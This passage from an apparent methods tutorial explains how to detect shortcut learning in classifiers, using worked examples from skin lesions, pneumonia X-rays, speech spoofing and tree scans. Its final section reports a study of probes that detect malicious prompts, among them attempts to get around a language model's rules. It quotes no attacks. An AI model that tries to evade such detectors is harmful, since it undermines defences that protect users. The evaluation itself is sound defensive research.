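L + (1 − L) × (a_A − a_B) / (q_A − q_B)

where the second term is the error due to unequal difficulty. This error can also hide a shortcut. With L = 0.5, a_A = 0.55 and a_B = 0.85, accuracy is 0.725 at both clinics and the formula returns zero, even though the model follows the ruler half the time. Equal accuracy across sources is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut. Differences in prevalence can distort the comparison further, and if the agreement rates are equal the formula divides by zero.

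Research on synthetic speech shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) studied test sets from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. They measured how well simple acoustic properties, such as the amount of silence around the words, separate real recordings from fake ones. This measure corresponds to the agreement rate, but for a cue with many possible values. Silence separated real from fake well in the 2019 set, less well in the 2021 set and hardly at all in ASVspoof 5, where the organisers had trimmed the silence.

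A detector that relied on silence should get worse from each set to the next. But the 2021 set also passes speech through telephone and internet codecs, and ASVspoof 5 uses new synthesis systems. Either change could raise the error rate of a detector that had never used silence. Error rates from the three sets are not enough to separate these causes, so Rubio and colleagues also altered the silence directly.

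### Comparing items within one source

Comparing items from the same source removes the effect of differences in difficulty between sources. In the simple model, accuracy is L + (1 − L) × a on cue-consistent items and (1 − L) × a on cue-conflicting ones, so the difference is L. At both clinics, the difference is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. For the model that ignored the ruler, the difference would be zero at both clinics, however sharp the photographs were.

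This comparison works only if the auditor knows the cue, the source contains some cue-conflicting items, and those items are as hard as the rest. The last condition is the hardest to check. For example, a photograph might lack a ruler because the lesion was too small to attract attention, and small lesions might be harder to classify.

One check is whether people find the same items hard. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues did this in *Think Twice* (2023) for SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a stretch of text from a given passage. They examined seven suspected cues, including the answer's length, its position in the passage and its distance from words in the question. For each cue, they split the questions into two groups at a threshold and compared a model's accuracy on the two.

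To allow for chance, they drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group. They then subtracted the upper end of the worse group's range from the lower end of the better group's, and counted the gap as zero if the ranges overlapped. This method is cautious, but they also searched for the threshold that gave the largest gap, which makes a chance gap more likely. Their stated confidence of about 95% doesn't account for that search.

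Three people had annotated each question in SQuAD's validation set, so the researchers could calculate the same gap for humans. The human gap was considerable only for answer length, probably because the exact boundaries of a long answer are harder to decide. Most models had a similar gap on this cue. Without the human comparison, an auditor might have reported answer length as a shortcut when most of the gap reflected difficulty. The comparison is imperfect, since models and people can find different things hard.

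Mikula and colleagues also warn that a gap can shrink because a model does worse on the easier group, so they report accuracy on the harder group alongside the gap.

If a researcher can add the cue to an item, the unedited item is a better control for difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures how often a language model picks a wrong multiple-choice option when a hint suggests it. The simplest measure counts every such answer, including those the model would have given anyway. The corrected measure counts only questions the model answered correctly without the hint. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without hints. With hints, it picks the suggested wrong option on 25 questions, including 10 it had already got wrong. The raw rate is 25%, and the corrected rate is 15 out of 70, or 21%.

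### Finding cues that nobody has listed

An error table can test only the cues that someone thought to record. If a task has data from two sources, comparing what a model relies on in each can suggest others. The best-known version for text comes from Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. It has three steps:

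1. Run one trained model on both datasets and give each word an importance score. The score comes from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the representation used for the final prediction. Rare words can get high scores by accident, so the method subtracts λ / log(1 + c), where c is the word's frequency and λ sets the size of the penalty.
2. Rescale the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one dataset's scores from the other's. Words that matter much more in the first dataset are its candidate shortcuts.
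3. Replace each candidate with synonyms and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. Discard the candidates for which it hardly changes.

The second step assumes that "great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews. But "delicious" also matters mainly in restaurant reviews, and it is a good sign of a positive opinion. The third step is meant to remove words like "delicious". Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in one kitchen review changed the model's prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that the model had learned something about that specific word.

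Wang and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative. They compared film reviews from a dataset called SST-2 with Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of kitchen products with reviews of electronics. Three crowd workers looked at each candidate in sample sentences and judged whether it determined the sentiment. If it didn't, it counted as a shortcut. This is the share of the top 50 words that passed as shortcuts after each step:

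| Dataset | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing the datasets helped every time, but on the film reviews it still left 48 false candidates out of 50. The synonym test helped more on both the film reviews and Yelp. The kitchen reviews were easy because most of the important words were already brands and utensils, such as "Cuisinart" and "thermometer".

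The crowd workers judged whether a word expresses an opinion, not whether the model relies on it. Attention weights are only a rough guide to which words the model relies on, as the researchers acknowledge. Hiding the confirmed shortcuts during training, testing or both changed accuracy on other review datasets by at most 1.4 percentage points, so these words probably had little effect on overall performance.

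A test with a known cue provides stronger evidence. Wang's team used a set of biographies labelled "surgeon" or "physician", in which earlier researchers had deliberately made gender predict the occupation. Six of the method's top ten words were on a list of 12 gendered words prepared in advance, and nine of the 12 were in its top 50. The method would still miss a cue word that mattered equally in both datasets, because it classifies such words as genuine.

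### Separating several influences with a regression

With several cues and many sources, some cells of the error table soon contain only a handful of items. A regression uses all the items together. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) use one to explain the score a classifier gives each item before it turns the score into a decision. In simplified form,

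score = μ + d × label + β × cue + group effect + residual

For speech, the label is 1 for a real recording and 0 for a fake. The coefficient d is the difference in score between real and fake recordings after adjusting for the cue, and β is how much the cue shifts the score. The group effect gives each speaker and synthesis system its own average, so one unusually convincing system has less influence on β. This is a mixed-effects model, which combines fixed effects, such as d and β, with random effects for the groups.

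The researchers first tested the method on cues they had planted. They added noise to only the real or only the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019 and trained detectors on the result. They measured performance by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real recordings as often as it accepts fakes. For a neural detector, the rate was at most 0.22% when the noise was on the same class in training and testing. When they moved the noise to the other class for testing, the rate was at least 99.8%, so the detector got almost everything wrong. In the regression, the planted noise had a coefficient of 0.598, compared with 0.501 for the true label. Adjusting the loudness instead affected the errors much less and had a coefficient of only 0.008.

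For the original recordings, they measured cues that were already there. To compare different cues on one scale, they converted each measurement w into a log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ = log [p(w | real) / p(w | fake)]

They estimated both probabilities from the training data. If w is the proportion of a clip that contains no speech, a positive ℓ means this proportion is more typical of real recordings, and an ℓ of zero means it doesn't help predict the label.

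Among real recordings, the neural detector's coefficient was 3.89 for the proportion of non-speech and −0.18 for the noise level. Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that non-speech had the stronger influence. Among fake recordings, though, the non-speech coefficient was −1.49. An older statistical detector showed the same reversal, with coefficients of 3.78 for real recordings and −2.67 for fake ones. Both detectors' scores clearly vary with the amount of non-speech, but a detector that simply followed this cue would have a positive coefficient for both classes, because a pause pattern typical of real speech would also raise the score of a fake.

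The group effects can also show which kind of source to split by. For both detectors, scores varied much more between synthesis systems than between speakers. For the neural detector, the variance was 2.71 between systems and about 0.5 between speakers. For the older one, the figures were about 9 and 0.1. A breakdown by synthesis system would therefore reveal more than one by speaker.

A second application, speaker verification, shows why the regression should not replace the error table. These systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. On VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews and other clips from YouTube, the average similarity score was 0.534 higher for recordings of the same person than for recordings of different people. Taking both clips from the same original recording added 0.171, nearly a third of that amount. Some of this increase may come from the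 shared room and microphone, and some from a person's voice sounding more alike on the same day.

Sharing a gender raised the error rate much more than sharing a country did, although the two had similar effects on the average score, adding 0.009 and 0.011 respectively. When the pairs of different people also differed in gender and country, the equal error rate was 0.69%. It rose to 0.83% when they shared a country and to 1.59% when they shared a gender. This is likely because false matches come from the few most similar pairs, and a change in the average is a poor guide to their scores.

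### Comparing the errors of two models

Another approach to unknown cues is to ask whether two models fail on the same items. If they use the same shortcut, their errors should coincide more than their accuracies would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. For independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected share is

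c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters, applied to these values:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same items.

The researchers applied it to 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They compared ResNet-50, a standard image network, with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other, but only 0.068 and 0.066 with human observers, who averaged 0.331 among themselves. CORnet-S therefore made nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50, despite its design.

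Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. A κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy, but a high κ could also come from images that every model gets wrong because they are blurred or mislabeled.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine that one classifier copies another's response with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, their error consistency, κ, equals the probability of copying. This becomes the simple model of cue-following when the copied classifier is a rule that uses only the cue, and the probability of copying is then L.

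At clinic B, the rule "malignant if there is a ruler" is right 60% of the time and the model is right 65% of the time. They are both right or both wrong on 77% of the photographs, compared with 53% expected by chance, so κ = 0.24 / 0.47 = 0.51. At clinic A, the same calculation gives (0.83 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.35, although L is 0.5 at both clinics. κ is lower at clinic A because the rule is right 90% of the time there, while the model is right only 80% of the time. Klein and colleagues show that κ equals the probability of copying whenever the copied classifier is right exactly half the time. To compare κ across sources, auditors could therefore select equal numbers of cue-consistent and cue-conflicting items from each.

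On multiple-choice tests, researchers can also check whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for 71 language models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether models came from the same company. Agreement was higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

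Shared wrong answers can come from a common misconception as well as from a surface cue. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for how tempting each wrong option is. For each pair of models, it estimates the expected agreement from the other models in the study. This makes it easier to find a shortcut that only a few models use, but it would also subtract the effect of a shortcut that they all use. The measure doesn't help on a benchmark with two labels, because two wrong answers to the same question are always identical.

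### How many items are enough

The precision of the within-source comparison depends mainly on the number of cue-conflicting items, which are usually rarer. Clinic A has 200 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.50 is about ±0.07. With a tenth as many photographs, only 20 would be cue-conflicting, and the interval would widen to about ±0.22.

Comparing sources also requires agreement rates that are far apart, because dividing by a small difference in q magnifies the random variation in accuracy. With 2,000 photographs from each clinic and agreement rates of 0.90 and 0.60, the interval for L is about ±0.09. With rates of 0.90 and 0.85, the interval would be about ±0.5, which is too wide to be useful.

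For more complicated measures, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw items at random with replacement until they have a sample as large as the original, recalculate the measure, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. If several items come from one patient or document, they should draw whole patients or documents, since related items provide less information than independent ones.

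Error consistency needs particularly large samples. Klein and colleagues found that its confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, because κ becomes unstable when there are few errors to compare. They also recalculated an influential comparison of 52 image models with human observers. Humans still agreed with each other more than with the models, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

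### Testing many cues at once

An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant cues at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the cues flagged. This may suit an early search, where someone will examine each flagged cue anyway.

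Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, applied the Bonferroni correction to all 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference dataset whose hypotheses gave away many of the labels. For a word that occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word reveals nothing. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

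SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. At a significance level of 1% before correction, z has to exceed about 4.96. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. In a large dataset, even a very weak association can therefore be statistically significant, so an auditor should also report the size of each association.

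Gardner's team argue that weak associations matter too, because in a real test of language understanding no single word should reveal the answer. They tested an SNLI-trained model on one-word inputs. On average, the model's predicted probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z for that label than for words with a low z. This evidence is limited because a one-word input is unlike anything in the training data.

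Corrections for multiple testing assume that each test's actual false alarm rate matches its stated rate. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of them raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. But when the researchers added a weak shortcut, only five detectors raised an alarm, so the rule would have missed it.

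Auditors can run a similar check on a real benchmark by shuffling the cue's values among items with the same source and label, then repeating the within-source analysis. Shuffling breaks any link between the cue and the model's errors, so the gap between cue-consistent and cue-conflicting items should be close to zero. If large gaps keep appearing, the procedure is producing false alarms.

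## Sources in which the labels occur at different rates

In the skin-lesion example, the cue was an object in the photograph, but the source also becomes a cue when a benchmark merges sources with different prevalence. An item from the source with a higher proportion of positives is more likely to be positive, whatever it shows. A model can then score better by using any trace of where an item came from, even one unrelated to the label within each source.

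The standard example is a study of pneumonia detection. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in one of them:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
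| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, keeping each patient's images on one side of the split. Indiana served only as an outside test. These are the AUCs on test images:

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both, pooled | Indiana |
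| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as the networks trained on each hospital alone. Its pooled AUC was much higher, at 0.931, even though it was no better than those networks at telling which of two patients at the same hospital had pneumonia.

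After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the researchers added a source-only baseline, which assigned every image its hospital's average pneumonia rate without using the image itself. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861.

A network has to recognise the hospital before it can use this cue. One trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals. Cropping out the marker would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, almost three quarters of the regions the network examined were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

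### Why pooling raises the AUC

AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative item, and in a pooled test set the two often come from different sources. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split the pooled AUC into pairs within a group and pairs across groups, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the version for two groups. Call the high-prevalence source H and the low-prevalence source L. Let p be the share of all positives that lie in H, and n the share of all negatives that lie in H. Then

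pooled AUC = p × n × AUC(H, H) + (1 − p) × (1 − n) × AUC(L, L) + p × (1 − n) × AUC(H, L) + (1 − p) × n × AUC(L, H)

where the first letter in each bracket is the source of the positive and the second is the source of the negative.

The source-only baseline gives every item in a source the same score. Pairs within a source are therefore ties, which count as half. It gets every pair right when the positive comes from H and the negative from L, and every pair wrong when it is the other way round. Its AUC is

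½ × p × n + ½ × (1 − p) × (1 − n) + p × (1 − n) = (1 + p − n) / 2

In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives from the two training hospitals, so p = 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 negatives, so n = 0.201. The formula gives (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857, close to the 0.861 measured on the test set, which is a sample of these images. The pairs divide up as follows:

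| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | Source-only baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | always right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | always wrong |

Only a quarter of the pairs test whether the network can detect pneumonia among patients from the same hospital. Pairs in which guessing from the hospital gives the wrong answer make up less than 2%, so a network could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its score.

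The same weights help to explain the 0.931. Imagine a model that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and within each hospital does exactly as well as the network trained on both. Its pooled AUC would be

0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.731 × 1 + 0.017 × 0 = 0.929

The reported score therefore requires no more skill at detecting pneumonia than the within-hospital scores already show.

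That doesn't prove the network sorted the images by hospital. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too sick to go to the radiology department, and a very ill patient may be easy to tell from a healthy outpatient on medical grounds alone. The NIH-trained network had no Mount Sinai images in its training data, so it could not have learned that pneumonia was more common there, yet its pooled AUC (0.773) was higher than its AUC at either hospital. A pooled score above every within-source score shows that pairs of images from different sources were easier to rank, but it doesn't show why they were easier.

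The baseline takes little computation for any benchmark that records sources. Each test item's score is the prevalence of the positive label among training items from the same source, and the baseline is the AUC of these scores. For two sources of equal size, it is only 0.55 when the prevalences are 55% and 45%, but 0.90 when they are 90% and 10%.

A source can be easy to recognise and still be nearly useless as a cue for the label. Zech's team found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. But the wards supplied about 94% of the positives and 92% of the negatives, so the formula gives an AUC of only 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone.

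### Varying the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues built five new training sets to test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall prevalence of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The source-only column below is calculated from the formula, and the other two are the study's results.

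| Prevalence at Mount Sinai and NIH | Source-only AUC | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled AUC rose as the imbalance grew, whichever hospital had more of the pneumonia cases. Moving the cases to NIH raised it from 0.739 to 0.849, but should have lowered it if the reason for the higher scores was that Mount Sinai's patients were more obviously ill. This is the best evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

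The evidence of harm at Indiana is weaker. The AUC there was highest for the balanced training set and lowest for the most unbalanced one, as expected if the networks had learned a shortcut. But with only 39 positive cases, the 95% confidence intervals for those two results overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The study's significance tests compare each network's pooled score with its Indiana score. The difference was negligible with balanced training data (0.739 and 0.732) and significant with the other four sets.

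The small number of cases also affects the main result. The network trained on both hospitals at their natural prevalence had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.885. This is clearly below its pooled AUC of 0.931, but not below its AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the training hospitals. It is also higher than the AUC of either single-hospital network at Indiana, though those intervals overlap too. The pooled AUC was therefore a poor forecast of the network's performance elsewhere, while the within-hospital AUCs were reasonable ones. The data don't show that combining the hospitals made the network worse for new patients.

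Software assigned the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, and it counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two hospital systems used stricter rules. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore reflects differences in labelling rather than in disease, but a network can exploit the gap whatever its cause.

### Where the errors should fall

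A model that has learned each source's prevalence should produce false positives in the high-prevalence source and false negatives in the low-prevalence one. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of disease = odds in that source × strength of the evidence in the image

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the image would be if the patient had the disease than if they didn't. The starting odds are 14,515 to 27,881, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 1,353 to 110,767, or 0.012, at NIH. Reaching a probability of 50% therefore takes evidence of strength 1.9 at Mount Sinai and 82 at NIH, so a faint shadow is enough for a diagnosis at Mount Sinai, while a fairly clear pneumonia can be missed at NIH.

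In the error table, positives from the high-prevalence source and negatives from the low-prevalence source are cue-consistent. The other two groups are cue-conflicting, and errors should be concentrated in them. An auditor has to count the errors using the same threshold for all sources. Within-source AUCs can't show this pattern, because adding a constant to every score from one hospital changes its errors but not the order of its patients. Zech's team chose a separate threshold for each test set so that the network always caught 95% of the positives, and they did not report errors by hospital for the pooled set.

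In *When More is Less*, a larger follow-up that did look at the errors, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals (108 combinations), they trained one network on the first hospital and another on both, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the label was present, and recorded the accuracy on the worst group.

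Adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy went up on the cue-consistent groups and down on the cue-conflicting ones. More data about the disease should not make a network worse at two combinations of hospital and label, so this is good evidence of a shortcut. Across all 108 combinations, the worst group was a cue-conflicting one 92 times. Two of the four groups are cue-conflicting, so this would happen about half the time if the hospital made no difference.

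For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm when the disease was less common there than at the original hospital. Adding a hospital nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often worsened detection of pneumonia. Compton's team suggest that a network relies more on hospital-specific cues when the disease itself is hard to detect.

They also tried removing negative images from the lower-prevalence hospital until the two rates matched. Of the 47 combinations in which adding the extra hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing helped in 45, but only 33 ended up better than training on one hospital. In the other 61 combinations, balancing made things worse 26 times, probably because it threw away data.

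### Scores that pooling lowers or reorders

Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a medical test that was equally accurate at two centres but gave higher readings at one. Pooling the results overstated the test's accuracy when 83% of patients at the centre with higher readings had the disease, compared with 36% at the other. It understated the accuracy when the proportion was 50% at both, because healthy patients at one centre often had higher readings than sick patients at the other.

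The remedy they describe is to compare each positive only with negatives from its own centre. The result is an average of the within-source AUCs, weighted by each source's share of the positives. For the network trained on both hospitals in the pneumonia study, that is

0.915 × 0.805 + 0.085 × 0.733 = 0.80

This figure is a better measure than 0.931 of how well the network finds pneumonia among one hospital's patients. But if a clinic puts patients from several hospitals on one waiting list, the comparisons across hospitals matter, and an auditor should report them separately in each direction.

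Kallus and Zhou compared defendants within and across racial groups, using a score for the risk of reoffending that was trained on data about American defendants. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests that it served Black defendants slightly better. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who committed a violent offence, the score rated the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%.

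Pooling can change which of two methods appears better. Suppose a score separates positives from negatives perfectly in each of four equally large sources with the same prevalence, but every item in one source scores above every item in the next. Each within-source AUC is 1, but the score ranks a positive above a negative from another source only half the time, so the pooled AUC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A mediocre score that behaves the same way in every source could easily have a higher pooled AUC.

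This construction comes from *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026). The researchers then looked for such reversals in real results by comparing every pair of 35 scores designed to predict when a language model's answer is wrong. The scores were calculated on 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one score did better than the other within all four tasks but did worse on some mixture of them. Converting each score's values to a common scale, based on their rank within each task, removed all 66 reversals. Because the researchers searched for mixtures that would cause a reversal, the count shows that reversals are possible with real data but doesn't measure how often they affect published rankings.

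The "source" in such a test can be as small as one question. Researchers often evaluate detectors of false statements by generating several answers to each question and pooling the answers across questions. A detector can then do well by recognising the questions that a model tends to get wrong. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore also reports an AUC that compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, however high its pooled AUC. The measure leaves out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, since they have no right answer to compare with a wrong one.

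### Sources with only one label

Prevalence differs most when one source contains only positives and the other only negatives. In that case p = 1 and n = 0, and the source-only baseline has an AUC of 1. Neither source contains both labels, so there is no within-source AUC for comparison. The Reuters news collection and a widely used collection of brain scans both have this structure.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited that collection, which has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images. Its compiler had merged three earlier datasets, taking the scans without tumours from one and the scans with tumours from the other two. The merged files don't record which dataset each image came from, so the auditors could not run a source-only baseline directly. They instead trained a classifier on file properties, as in the earlier audit of children's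 chest X-rays. Without any information about anatomy, it distinguished scans with tumours from scans without them with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Eight standard image networks scored between 0.965 and 0.989.

The networks never saw the file properties, but they could still have identified the source from the pixels, for example from the framing or brightness. The classifier was much less accurate at separating all four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour), scoring 0.652 where guessing gives 0.25. The lower accuracy makes sense if the file properties mainly identify the source of the tumour-free scans.

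The usual repair for such a benchmark is to delete duplicates. In this one, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical copy in the training data, and deleting the duplicates raised the networks' average balanced accuracy by 0.009. This repair does not remove the link between source and label, so someone who ran only that check might wrongly conclude that the benchmark was sound.

The audit leaves open the possibility that the networks learned what a tumour looks like. Their average score on the four-class task fell by only 0.030 on 559 scans from another collection, after the auditors had removed every image that overlapped with the training collection. This is mild evidence of real skill. It is weaker because the second collection was also one of the three sources of the training collection, so the remaining scans may share quirks with the training images.

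When a benchmark has many sources and many labels, the problem can affect only some of the labels. FOR-species20K, a benchmark for identifying tree species from laser scans, combines 25 datasets and 33 species, and 18 of the species occur in only one dataset. In *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, Lee and Benes (2026) built a network that raised the best score on the benchmark's hidden test from 79.5% to 85.0%, then investigated what the score measured. The hidden test has a similar number of trees from each species, so roughly half of its trees belong to species for which recognising the dataset narrows the answer considerably. One dataset contains only one species, and the network correctly identified 99.95% of its 1,958 trees.

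Lee and Benes could predict which dataset a tree came from with 69% accuracy, using only the probabilities that the network gave to each species. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 19% of the time. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable, because correctly identifying a species that occurs in only one dataset also identifies the dataset. But accuracy was still 60% among species found in several datasets. In a separate test on Norway spruce alone, simple geometric measurements were enough to predict which of 12 datasets a tree came from with 91% accuracy, so the scans themselves differ strongly by source.

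When the network was wrong, it predicted a species from the tree's own dataset 63% of the time. This could happen because the network recognises the dataset or because neighbouring trees look alike. About half of all the errors came from one dense forest of broadleaved trees with similar crowns, so the resemblance between trees probably accounts for many of them.

Withholding data is a clearer test. The researchers retrained the network without a species' trees from the dataset being tested, but kept at least 50 trees of that species from other datasets that used the same type of scanner. On 5,566 trees, accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. In one of the five rounds, they also tried removing the same number of trees at random. Accuracy was then 94%, compared with 45% when they removed trees by dataset, so the loss of training examples doesn't explain the fall. The shortcut may not explain all of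 it either, because trees in another forest may grow differently. The researchers could not use this test on the 18 species that occur in only one dataset, which is why Lee and Benes recommend collecting every species from at least two independent sources.

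## Testing on a source the model has never seen

Lee and Benes measured how much their tree classifier depended on a dataset by retraining it without that dataset's trees. A leave-one-source-out test does this for every source in turn. A model that relies on a source's quirks should do worse on that source when it hasn't been trained on it.

1. Decide what counts as a source, and group sources that are really the same, such as two releases of one collection.
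2. Withhold one source. Use only the others to train the model, choose its settings and set the decision threshold.
3. Score the model on the withheld source.
4. Train a second model on a mixture that includes part of the withheld source, with the same total amount of training data, and score it on the same test items.
5. Repeat for every source and report each result separately.

The result for source s is

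drop(s) = score on s after training with s − score on s after training without s

Many studies skip the fourth step and use the ordinary cross-validation score over all sources as the comparison. This takes less work, but the gap may then partly reflect differences between the test items.

A large drop in performance on the withheld source means that the model had learned something from that source that it could not learn from the others. This could be a shortcut or legitimate knowledge, such as what a rare disease looks like when only one hospital treats it. A small drop is reassuring only if the withheld source doesn't share a shortcut with the rest.

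### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts sent to language models. Papers on such classifiers often report AUCs above 0.99. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets contain requests for harmful content, some contain attempts to get around a model's rules, and others contain ordinary questions or emails. Two datasets use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to withhold.

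The classifiers were linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The main probe used logistic regression on the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message.

In five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, this probe had an AUC of 0.996. With the tested dataset withheld from training, the AUC was 0.912. Probes on three other language models also did worse:

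| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset withheld | Reported gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap nearer 17 points than 16.5, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

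Six datasets have an official test set, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on the same dataset with and without its training examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
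| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
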